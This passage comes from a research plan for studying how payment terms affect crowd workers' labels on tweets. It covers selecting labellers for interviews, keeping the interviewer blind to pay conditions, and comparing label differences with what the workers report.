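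After all of this, the researchers would interview labellers chosen for their patterns of labels. The most useful would include those who often labelled against their own opinion, those who never did, those who changed many labels on the repeated tweets, and those who flagged unusually many or few. Six people from each group would make 24 interviews. In the fairness study by Arzberger and colleagues, only one in six of those invited took part, so the researchers might have to invite about 144. The interviewer should not know which payment terms a worker had, because knowing could influence the questions.

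Researchers could then compare the effect of payment on the labels with what the workers say about it:

| | Interviewees say payment affected their labels | Interviewees say it did not |
|---|---|---|
| The payment groups labelled differently | Workers seem to recognise a real influence | Payment mattered, but workers did not notice or did not admit it |
| The payment groups labelled alike | Workers worried about payment, but it had little effect overall | There is no sign that payment mattered in this task |

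If uncertain pay makes some workers flag more tweets and others flag fewer, the group averages could be the same even though many labels changed. The repeated tweets and the workers' own opinions would help to reveal this, because labels in the group with uncertain pay would differ more often from what the workers themselves thought. The interviewer could show these workers the tweets where their labels and opinions differed and ask what they had expected the requester to want.
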